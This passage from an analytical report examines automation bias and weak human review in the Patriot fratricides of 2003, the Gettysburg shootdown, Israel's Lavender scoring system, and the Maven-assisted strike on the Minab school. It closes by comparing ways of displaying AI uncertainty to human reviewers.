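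The RAF Board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but FlightGlobal, a trade publication, called them "newly trained". Both could be accurate, since a crew could have completed all the required training shortly before the war. The training requirement could also have been too low.

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found three shortfalls:

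- The encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not skies in which friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

The first finding affects how strongly a missing IFF reply should count as evidence of a missile. Suppose missiles never reply. If one friendly aircraft in 100 also fails to reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the target is a missile by 100. If one in ten fails to reply, it multiplies those odds by only ten. Commanders knew from exercises that Mode 4 IFF was unreliable, so both the software and the crews should have given missing replies less weight.

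### Hawley's explanation

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot units had got into this position. He described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the study.

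His explanation begins with decisions made long before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to supervise the system, without testing whether people could do that job. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, without testing whether they could.

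Army culture made the problem worse. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged crews to trust it. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The RAF Board described the crews' training in almost the same terms. Hawley also reports that after 1991 the Army used less experienced crews, trained them less, and often put inexperienced people in key positions.

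Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if a person sits at the controls. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets a higher standard for human control, requiring that a decision to fire come from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation.

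Hawley had a personal stake in this explanation, because he had warned about automated air defence in a 1992 paper. He reports that one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But his word is not the only support for the argument, since the Army board, the RAF Board and the Defense Science Board all criticised the same habit of trusting the system.

Hawley's diagnosis of automation bias is harder to establish. The laboratory experiments could show bias because participants had correct gauges in front of them and didn't use them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a missile symbol, no IFF reply and no direct link to headquarters. They followed a wrong classification, but nothing in the public account shows that they ignored clear evidence against it. The case for bias may be stronger for the F/A-18, because the Army board thought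 there was enough evidence to stop that engagement after launch, although Hawley dismisses this judgment as hindsight.

### Which explanation fits both shootdowns?

A transponder reply, narrower criteria, a better picture of the airspace or a longer wait might each have saved the Tornado, so it is hard to rank the causes from that case alone. Comparing it with the F/A-18 shootdown helps.

| Explanation | Tornado | F/A-18 |
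|---|---|---|
| Transponder fault | A reply would have prevented the classification | Irrelevant to a false track, if Hawley is right |
| Faulty classification | Criteria were too broad | The system reported a missile that wasn't there, or took an aircraft for one |
| Isolated battery | No direct link to headquarters | Two batteries and headquarters were in contact and shared the mistake |
| Training | Crew had not practised spotting false alarms | Director did not realise, or forgot, that "ready" meant "fire" |

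Isolation clearly mattered in the first case. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concludes that this left them with only one way to identify friendly aircraft, which failed. But better links would not necessarily have saved White. Links help most when they bring in different information, and the people who were in contact seem to have reinforced one another's mistake.

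Faulty classification and inadequate training are the explanations that best fit both cases. The two are connected, because an operator who has never learned how the software fails is unlikely to notice when it does.

### Who answered for the deaths

The RAF Board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with the rules of engagement. Central Command found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

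The second case was less clear. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command's investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, although its public summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman still said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that the Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director, but he does not say whether this happened. The two statements need not conflict, because a reprimand can be an administrative measure in the US Army.

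Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters he did not hold "these young men responsible".

The shootdowns fit the idea of a moral crumple zone poorly, because the public findings mostly protected the operators and several inquiries pointed to designers, trainers and commanders. Yet the only person an inquiry is known to have singled out for punishment was an operator. In the public accounts, nobody was held personally accountable for releasing software with known classification problems or for keeping those problems out of the training.

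The case also does not look like a true responsibility gap. Someone received the operational test results, and someone could have narrowed the criteria or warned the crews. Attributing the accident to eight factors gave a fairer account of it, but also made it less likely that any of these people would answer for their part.

The families also waited a long time for answers. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death. The British investigation into the Tornado shootdown took 12 months, partly because it was difficult to get American technical data in a usable format, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*.

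### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can get permission, so the restriction largely removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. It was still in place in 2017.

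The Army later replaced the improvised use of standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement. This addresses the confusion that led to White's death more directly than a warning to be careful would. The system also no longer fires if the operator does nothing.

The British changes focused on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The ministry said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

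Training improved less. The Army added scenarios like those of 2003 and began teaching crews that the system could be wrong. But Hawley reports that training did not become substantially longer and operators still changed jobs before they became proficient. His team demonstrated a course built around repeated practice on hard cases with expert feedback. Afterward, units could buy extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered more important.

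A new software version, tested in 2006, was supposed to fix many of the problems from the war, but fratricides still happened too often in the test. The crews had not met their training goals beforehand, so the test can't show how much the software contributed, only that changing it was not enough on its own. Years later, Hawley still saw fratricides when tests didn't follow the script.

### The comparison with Aegis

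The Navy's Aegis system links radar, computers and missiles on cruisers and destroyers and, like Patriot, can engage targets automatically. If Navy crews used this automation more safely, that would support Hawley's view that the Army's training and culture were a large part of the problem.

The Army evidently drew on the Navy's example in its 2006 test, which included a new battalion-level command post similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The Army had accepted that "two people inside a van" were no longer enough to run an engagement. Hawley also contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organisations", such as nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, which stay alert to small signs of trouble.

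But Aegis crews have made similar mistakes. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, an accident that Hawley thinks Patriot's developers should have learned from. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a Navy investigation whose findings resemble those from 2003 in many ways. The cruiser Gettysburg's IFF equipment and its data link with other units had been failing for weeks. The Gettysburg and the carrier had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and their joint training had been rushed. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and wrongly assumed that the IFF and data link were working. The captain had lost track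 of the situation, and the team in the combat information centre could not help him catch up.

A bigger team therefore does not guarantee better scrutiny, especially if its members share the same false belief. The Gettysburg case also makes it hard to attribute the Patriot shootdowns to something unique to the Army. That does not excuse the Army, because rushed training and neglected equipment were organisational failures in the Navy too. A few famous accidents are not enough to show which service used its automation more safely. That would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked in combat and how often it misclassified them.

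The services treated their commanders differently. The Navy removed the Gettysburg's captain within about a month, and the fleet commander later wrote that he too had failed to assess the accumulated risk. A captain answers for everything on a ship, so it is easy to identify who is responsible, whereas the decisions behind the Patriot shootdowns were spread over two decades and several organisations. But removing a captain does not repair a data link, and aircrew on the Truman complained that nobody was acting to prevent another shootdown.

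### Would a confidence score have helped?

The Patriot crews acted on labels, so the case shows that people can trust a system too much even when it displays no confidence score. It can't show whether a score would have made the crews more or less careful.

A calibrated score could have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decide whether to wait. Suppose that waiting 20 seconds would reveal the mistake for four out of five aircraft misclassified as missiles, but would raise the chance of a real missile getting through by 10 percentage points. If shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are equally bad, the crew should fire immediately only if they are at least 89% sure that the missile is real. A symbol that looks the same at 60% and 99% confidence doesn't help them judge whether they have reached that threshold.

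Calibrating a score for Iraq would have been difficult, however, because a change in the base rate could have made it badly wrong, as with the fraud score. If the developer had calibrated it on equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, but the skies held 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, a score of 0.99 would have meant only about a 2% chance that the object was a missile. An uncorrected 0.99 could have made the crew even more certain of a wrong label. The RAF Board identified a similar problem when it criticised the use of criteria based on missiles worldwide, although the Iraqi threat was much narrower.

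Even a perfectly accurate confidence score might not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. A low score could have led the tactical director to doubt the track. But according to Hawley, the director had not decided to fire, and most needed to know that moving the launchers to ready would make them fire automatically.

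## Reporting on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The public record on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran is much thinner than that on the Patriot shootdowns, which official inquiries reconstructed in some detail. It consists mostly of journalists' interviews with anonymous sources, short official replies, and leaks from an American investigation that the Pentagon has not released. The systems also displayed different information. The Israeli one reportedly rated people from 1 to 100, whereas reports on the best-known case in Iran describe a recommended target and a warning that its record was out of date.

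### A rating for people in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system. The investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and spoke anonymously. They said Lavender rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone rated above a threshold could become a target. The officers said the threshold changed during the war and the list of potential targets contained up to 37,000 people at its peak.

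The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were right. The military then let staff act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

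At that speed, a single officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch very few errors, because most people the software wrongly marked were presumably men too. If one in 20 of them were women and the officer caught every one, the chance that an approved name was right would rise from 90% to 90.5%.

The rating determined who went on the list, but the published accounts don't make clear whether the officer doing the 20-second check saw the number. An officer who saw only a name would have known that the rating was above the threshold, but not by how much. Lavender is therefore better evidence about what happens when an organisation sets a threshold and leaves almost no time for review than about the effects of displaying confidence scores.

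One officer also described what Cummings calls a moral buffer. Everyone in the unit had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the officer said, and "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The officer meant this partly as praise, having more trust in a statistical method than in a grieving soldier. This one person's account doesn't show that feeling less responsible led anyone to check less.

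### What a 10% error rate means

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The military didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't the number of people it killed by mistake. The figure also doesn't include civilians who died because they were near a target.

The 90% figure is less precise than it sounds. If staff checked 300 names and 90% were right, the usual margin of sampling error would put the true error rate between about 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as right. If they accepted anyone with a loose connection to Hamas, they could report 90% accuracy even if many people on the list had never fought.

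Because the base rate was low, as in the benefits example, the list could be wrong one time in ten even though the software left over 99.8% of uninvolved residents off it. Neither figure is much help in judging whether a particular person was listed by mistake. Suppose 20,000 of the 37,000 people listed had very high ratings and only 2% of those were wrong. Then 400 of the 3,700 errors would be in that group, and 3,300 would be among the other 17,000 people. Someone in the second group would have a 19% chance of being on the list by mistake, nearly ten times the chance for someone in the first. The risk could be higher still for some people, such as someone who had recently bought a militant's old phone.

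Lowering the threshold makes the average even more misleading. If commanders added another 5,000 people and 40% of them were wrong, the average error rate would rise only from 10% to 13.6%. An officer who remembered the original test would still think of each new name as 90% certain. A test at one threshold doesn't measure the error rate among people added by a lower one, so the military would have had to sample again each time it lowered the threshold.

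Other tools can add their own errors. Human Rights Watch describes a system called "Where's Daddy?", which tracks phones and notifies operators when a marked person enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home. Phones change hands, and location data can be imprecise. If the identification and the location were each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, both would be right in 81% of cases.

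### The military's denial

The Israeli military rejected the +972 account in an April 2024 statement and denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

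The second part of this reply and the officers' account could both be true, because the officers described what happened in practice rather than what the directive required. The military could settle the question by releasing records of how long analysts spent on each name, what material they opened and how often they rejected a name. A high rejection rate would be good evidence that the checks were real.

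The denial that software predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch points to a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. This evidence doesn't depend on the anonymous officers, since it comes from a military officer whose position is known and who spoke before the war.

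The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier is trained on some known members of one group and a large unlabelled population that contains both members and non-members. It is then used to find people who resemble the known members. Ordinary training instead uses confirmed examples of both groups, such as fraudulent and honest claims. A book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, mentions possible signs such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, though many civilians also change phones and addresses in a war.

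This method makes it hard to turn a score into a probability. A standard result, published by Elkan and Noto in 2008, gives the relationship as

P(member | data) = P(already on the known list | data) / c,

where *c* is the share of all members who are already on the known list. Suppose the model gives someone a 40% chance of being on that list. If the military already knows half of all members, the person has an 80% chance of being a member. If it already knows 80% of them, the chance is 50%. The military can't calculate *c* without knowing how many members it has missed.

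The formula also assumes that the known members are a random sample of all members, but an intelligence service is unlikely to have such a sample. The members it finds first may be those who use their phones carelessly, and the model could then learn to recognise careless phone use.

Human Rights Watch's claim that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too strong as a description of the method in general, because staff could measure errors directly by investigating a random sample of marked people, as the officers say they did. But with this method, a rating of 80 need not correspond to an 80% chance of anything, and nobody outside the military has seen a test of whether it does.

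Human Rights Watch objects on legal grounds that a rating system starts by treating everyone as a possible suspect, although the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. This objection applies whatever the system's error rate. The organisation also says it could not document when and where the military used these tools, so its assessment supports the claim that such a tool exists more strongly than any claim about a particular strike.

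### What Maven shows its users

The American military started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage automatically. The name now covers both the detection algorithms and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources.

Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. Object detectors usually attach a confidence score to each object they find, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether Maven's users see one.

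Such a score might not have addressed whether the people targeted were civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 attack in Syria during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

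If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. A well-calibrated score of 0.99 for "vehicle" would have given no reason to be confident that the occupants were fighters, though a commander in a hurry might have thought it did.

By 2026, Maven helped plan strikes as well as detect objects. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that it combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a shared picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit a target and proposed how to attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes an interface in which staff click, drag and drop to plan strikes, while the system suggests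 targets and helps rank priorities.

*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that during planning for the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The ranking reflected how important a target was, not how certain its identification was. An enemy headquarters could rank first even if the intelligence on its address was poor. None of these accounts mentions a probability on the screen.

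Reports differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude contributed. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and The New York Times (2026) reports that it did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Even a summary can influence who gets attacked, for example if it leaves out the age of a photograph.

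The head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". This fits the Pentagon's directive requiring human judgment over the use of force, but the number of targets raises doubts about how much judgment each one received. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Many of these targets came from months of planning, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 would understate the time spent on each, but someone still had to check that the information on each was current.

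### Did Maven reduce civilian deaths?

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of Maven's early use, which appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after the military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, and that there is no evidence Maven reduced it. Supporters of AI targeting argue that it makes attacks more precise.

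The analysis fairly challenges the claim of greater precision, but it can't show that Maven caused the increase. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, and the number of strikes grew over the next two years. More strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians whatever software the military used. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars, which also suggests that other aspects of the campaign mattered.

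Researchers also cannot compare strikes that used Maven with those that did not, because the military keeps that information classified. The same before-and-after method could make Maven look good in Iraq and Syria. The military introduced it there in the same month, after the battles of Mosul and Raqqa had ended, so civilian deaths would probably have fallen anyway. A useful study would compare civilian deaths per strike for similar targets, under the same rules, with and without the software.

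### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157. Iranian state media had earlier reported higher figures.

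The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. According to the Post's analysis of satellite images, a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, and it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

Some people suspected early on that AI was to blame. The Pentagon had advertised its use of AI in the war and was in a public dispute with Anthropic over how it could use Claude. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about how extensively AI was used in the strikes. President Trump suggested that Iran itself had hit the school, although the weapon appeared to be a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

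### "Human error"

On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a Pentagon investigation. According to Futurism's summary, CENTCOM officers had created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Investigators were still examining whether AI had contributed, but officials told the newspaper that the strike was ultimately "human error" regardless of what the investigators found.

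That explanation is true of almost any strike that a person approves, so it could not have been a finding about AI. Early headlines about Three Mile Island similarly blamed the operators before anyone had studied the control room. CENTCOM declined to answer the Post's questions about the strike and AI, citing the investigation.

A week later, Albergotti argued more specifically that people were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing. They said the base would have been on a target list the US had built over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike and could have requested an automated comparison of old and new satellite images. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

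The argument about the target list is persuasive, and a former senior defence official told the Post much the same, but it doesn't rule out a role for Maven. A site can enter a database through human error, and software can then recommend it years later. Albergotti's point about internet searches also concerns what AI could have done rather than what Maven did. If staff wrongly expected the software to run such a check, its ability to do so would have made the misunderstanding more dangerous.

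### A note in an unconnected tool

The Los Angeles Times then reported that an American intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019. According to The Decoder's account of this reporting, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the finding never reached commanders.

That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and a government watchdog criticised the system in 2020. The DIA, which oversees both, did not directly address the flaws and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

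A mistake like this is difficult to catch on the approval screen. An officer who opened the record would have seen the site listed as a naval facility, and so would a second officer who checked the first one's work. In the checking rule, *d* would be close to zero for anyone who looked only at the database. It would be much higher for someone who looked at a recent photograph, because satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of children playing in the yard.

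Old data may not be the whole explanation, either. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. If the report is accurate, the imagery was from 2019, several years after the wall and separate entrances appeared, so someone could have noticed the change even in the old picture.

Responsibility for the record was unclear too. The Post reports that each site in the database is assigned to an agency that must keep its record up to date. A person familiar with the process thought the agency in this case was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the DIA. The US also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but the reporting does not establish whether it used this procedure for the school.

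### The warnings about old intelligence

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was years out of date. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises the report, which cited three people familiar with the decisions. The warnings were part of the database staff used to develop targets, and a target with a warning could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to the sources, officers ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency".

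A White House official replied that the investigation was continuing and that the US does not target civilians. The Pentagon referred questions to CENTCOM, which declined to comment.

The warning showed that a record was old, but not how likely it was to be wrong, so it was not a confidence score. A ten-year-old record of a mountain tunnel may still be accurate, while one of a building in a growing town may not be. If most records carried the same warning, it would also have done little to help commanders decide which to check first.

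Commanders could still have used common sense. According to Harici's account, analysts could not update every record in time, so they gave priority to moving targets and immediate threats and left fixed sites for later. Buildings do not move, so this was reasonable, but the military could usually also have postponed an attack on a building until somebody had looked at it. Instead, it attacked this site on the first day without updating the record.

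Checking probably required little work compared with the harm at stake. Suppose only one in 500 old records of fixed sites failed to show that the site was full of civilians, and an analyst needed two hours to check a recent image of each site. Finding that one site would take 1,000 hours, or 20 hours each for 50 analysts. This would be well worth doing to prevent 156 deaths, unless the delay put many other lives at risk.

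CNN's sources said that Hegseth's cuts had reduced CENTCOM's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one full-time employee. If so, an explanation limited to the officer who approved the target leaves out the decision to cut staff, which made the officer's job harder.

### Overreliance on Maven

In September, reporting on the investigation focused on AI again. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg report based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site.

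According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting from 19 September, this overreliance involved some staff expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

If this account is right, staff made an omission error by taking the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was sound, although Maven may never have been checking for that. This would differ from trusting a high score, because it could happen without the software showing a confidence score. Telling users what a system does not check might therefore matter more here than displaying its confidence.

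CNN reported that commanders bypassed a warning, which is hard to reconcile with the September reports that some staff were waiting for a warning from Maven. The difference affects who is to blame. Different people may have used different screens, or the warning may have stayed in the database when Maven imported the record.

| What may have happened | What the approving officer saw | Main failure |
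|---|---|---|
| The officer saw the warning and approved the target to save time | A recommendation and a warning that the record was old | A deliberate decision to skip a check |
| The warning did not carry over from the database to Maven | A recommendation without a warning | A design fault, and a false assumption about what Maven checked |
| So many records carried the warning that officers stopped reading it | The same warning on a large share of targets | A pace of work that left no time to respond to warnings |

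An officer in the first case would deserve much more blame than one in the second. The third would shift some of the blame to whoever demanded so many targets so quickly. All three could also be true of different officers, since several people handle a target before a commander approves it.

In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment is compatible with all three cases. Bloomberg likewise described Maven as informing human decisions and did not report that the system had ordered the attack.

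### What anonymous sources can't settle

Anonymous sources were probably the only way to learn any of this while both militaries kept their records secret. They can show that a problem existed, especially when satellite images or public documents support them, but they are much less useful for showing how common it was. Six officers can describe how they and their colleagues used Lavender, but readers don't know whether other units did the same or whether officers who carefully checked targets chose not to speak.

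Agreement among several sources may also be weaker confirmation than it appears. CNN's and Bloomberg's sources could have read the same draft report or heard the same briefing, just as the two Patriot batteries' radars may have suffered the same interference.

Sources can also have reasons to favour one explanation. Former targeting officials may want to defend the technology they helped build, staff who lost colleagues to budget cuts may want to blame the cuts, and Palantir has an interest in blaming the data. These motives don't make their explanations wrong. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, might have been expected to defend the system, but he told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

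Claims about causes are the hardest to check. To show that overreliance on Maven led to the strike, investigators would need to know what staff believed the software did and what they would have done without it. They could use system logs to check whether a warning appeared on the approving officer's screen, how long the record was open and whether anyone looked at a recent image. The laboratory experiments on automation bias needed the same kind of evidence to determine whether people had failed to look or had decided to trust the machine.

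The Pentagon may have such evidence, but an unpublished report can't settle the argument. It reportedly concludes that flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI contributed, but the public doesn't know how much weight it gives to each. "Overreliance" could refer to one inexperienced analyst or to the way the whole command worked.

### An investigation without a published result

An officer from outside CENTCOM led the investigation. The findings went to CENTCOM in April, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). According to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), by the partisan outlet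 Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

Secrecy may also have kept the military from learning from the Minab strike. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the DIA, normally carry out a third stage of damage assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and that CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from the need to examine failures going back years.

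The official's explanation is plausible because an accident with causes spread over a decade takes time to investigate. But the US was still attacking targets in Iran while commanders waited. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Officers who trust Maven too much are unlikely to correct themselves if they never learn which of its recommendations were wrong.

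The UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. According to Crust News, the mission said that leaving the target database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

The dispute only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The first explanations blamed analysts and officers and largely cleared the software, as Elish would predict. Later reports blamed senior commanders, old databases, staff cuts and misplaced trust in Maven. The warning about old data seems to have made commanders look worse, since it is harder to excuse an error that a system had flagged. But the Pentagon has not published a finding about who was at fault, and Trump told Fox News in July that there may never be a conclusive report. Still, it should be possible to identify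 the agency assigned to the record, the officer who approved the target and the people who set the pace of the campaign.

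## Tests of ways to show uncertainty and organise review

Software can show an operator the same uncertainty about an output in several forms, and an organisation can also change the review steps around the display. In the earlier example, the software flagged a benefits claim because of an employment record belonging to someone else with the same name. Suppose the software scores four possible explanations for each flag. For this one it gives 0.88 to undeclared work, 0.07 to a mix-up between two people, 0.03 to late paperwork and 0.02 to no problem at all.

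As before, phoning the employer costs £20 and catches half of all errors, and wrongly stopping the payments does £1,000 of harm. If the scores are calibrated, the call is worth £60, so the officer should make it. The screen could show the flag in any of these ways:

| Format | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Percentage | Undeclared work: 88% |
| Coarse grade | Undeclared work: high confidence |
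| Natural frequency | Undeclared work. Of 100 cases like this, 12 were wrong |
| Verbal doubt | I'm not sure, but this looks like undeclared work |
| Conformal prediction set | Undeclared work, or a mix-up between two people |

### Percentages, grades and counts

A percentage gives the officer the number needed to apply the checking rule. In the experiments on displayed confidence, percentages helped people decide when to doubt an AI but did not always improve their final answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that the usefulness of a percentage also depends on the task.

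One of their experiments used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. People working alone were right 25% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer were right 54% to 61% of the time, depending on what else was on the screen. The group that also saw the probability of each option did best, but with 20 people per group, the differences between the AI groups could easily be due to chance.

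Another experiment gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right on six out of ten.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
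| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities rejected 45% of the AI's right answers, which cancelled out the benefit of correcting more of its wrong ones. The language model's explanations worked much better, perhaps because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question. But on the visual puzzles, the group with language-model explanations corrected only 16% of wrong answers, the lowest of any group. An explanation might not help with the flagged claim either, because it would accurately cite the wages in the employment record and give the officer no reason to suspect that the record belonged to someone else.

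A coarse grade hides differences that matter to the officer. If "high" covers every score from 0.85 up, the phone call is worth £75 at the bottom of the band and almost nothing at the top. Grades also create artificial jumps at their edges, like the one that affected Kentucky's bail judges. Their advantage is that they don't imply more precision than the agency's data supports. If investigators have followed up only 100 similar flags and found 88 right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%.

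"Of 100 cases like this, 12 were wrong" gives the same error rate as a percentage would, and also shows how many cases the rate is based on. Someone must investigate some outcomes before the statement can honestly be displayed, whereas software can produce a percentage without checking any. But the agency has to decide which cases count as "like this", and the error count will be too low if the agency learns of errors only through successful appeals.

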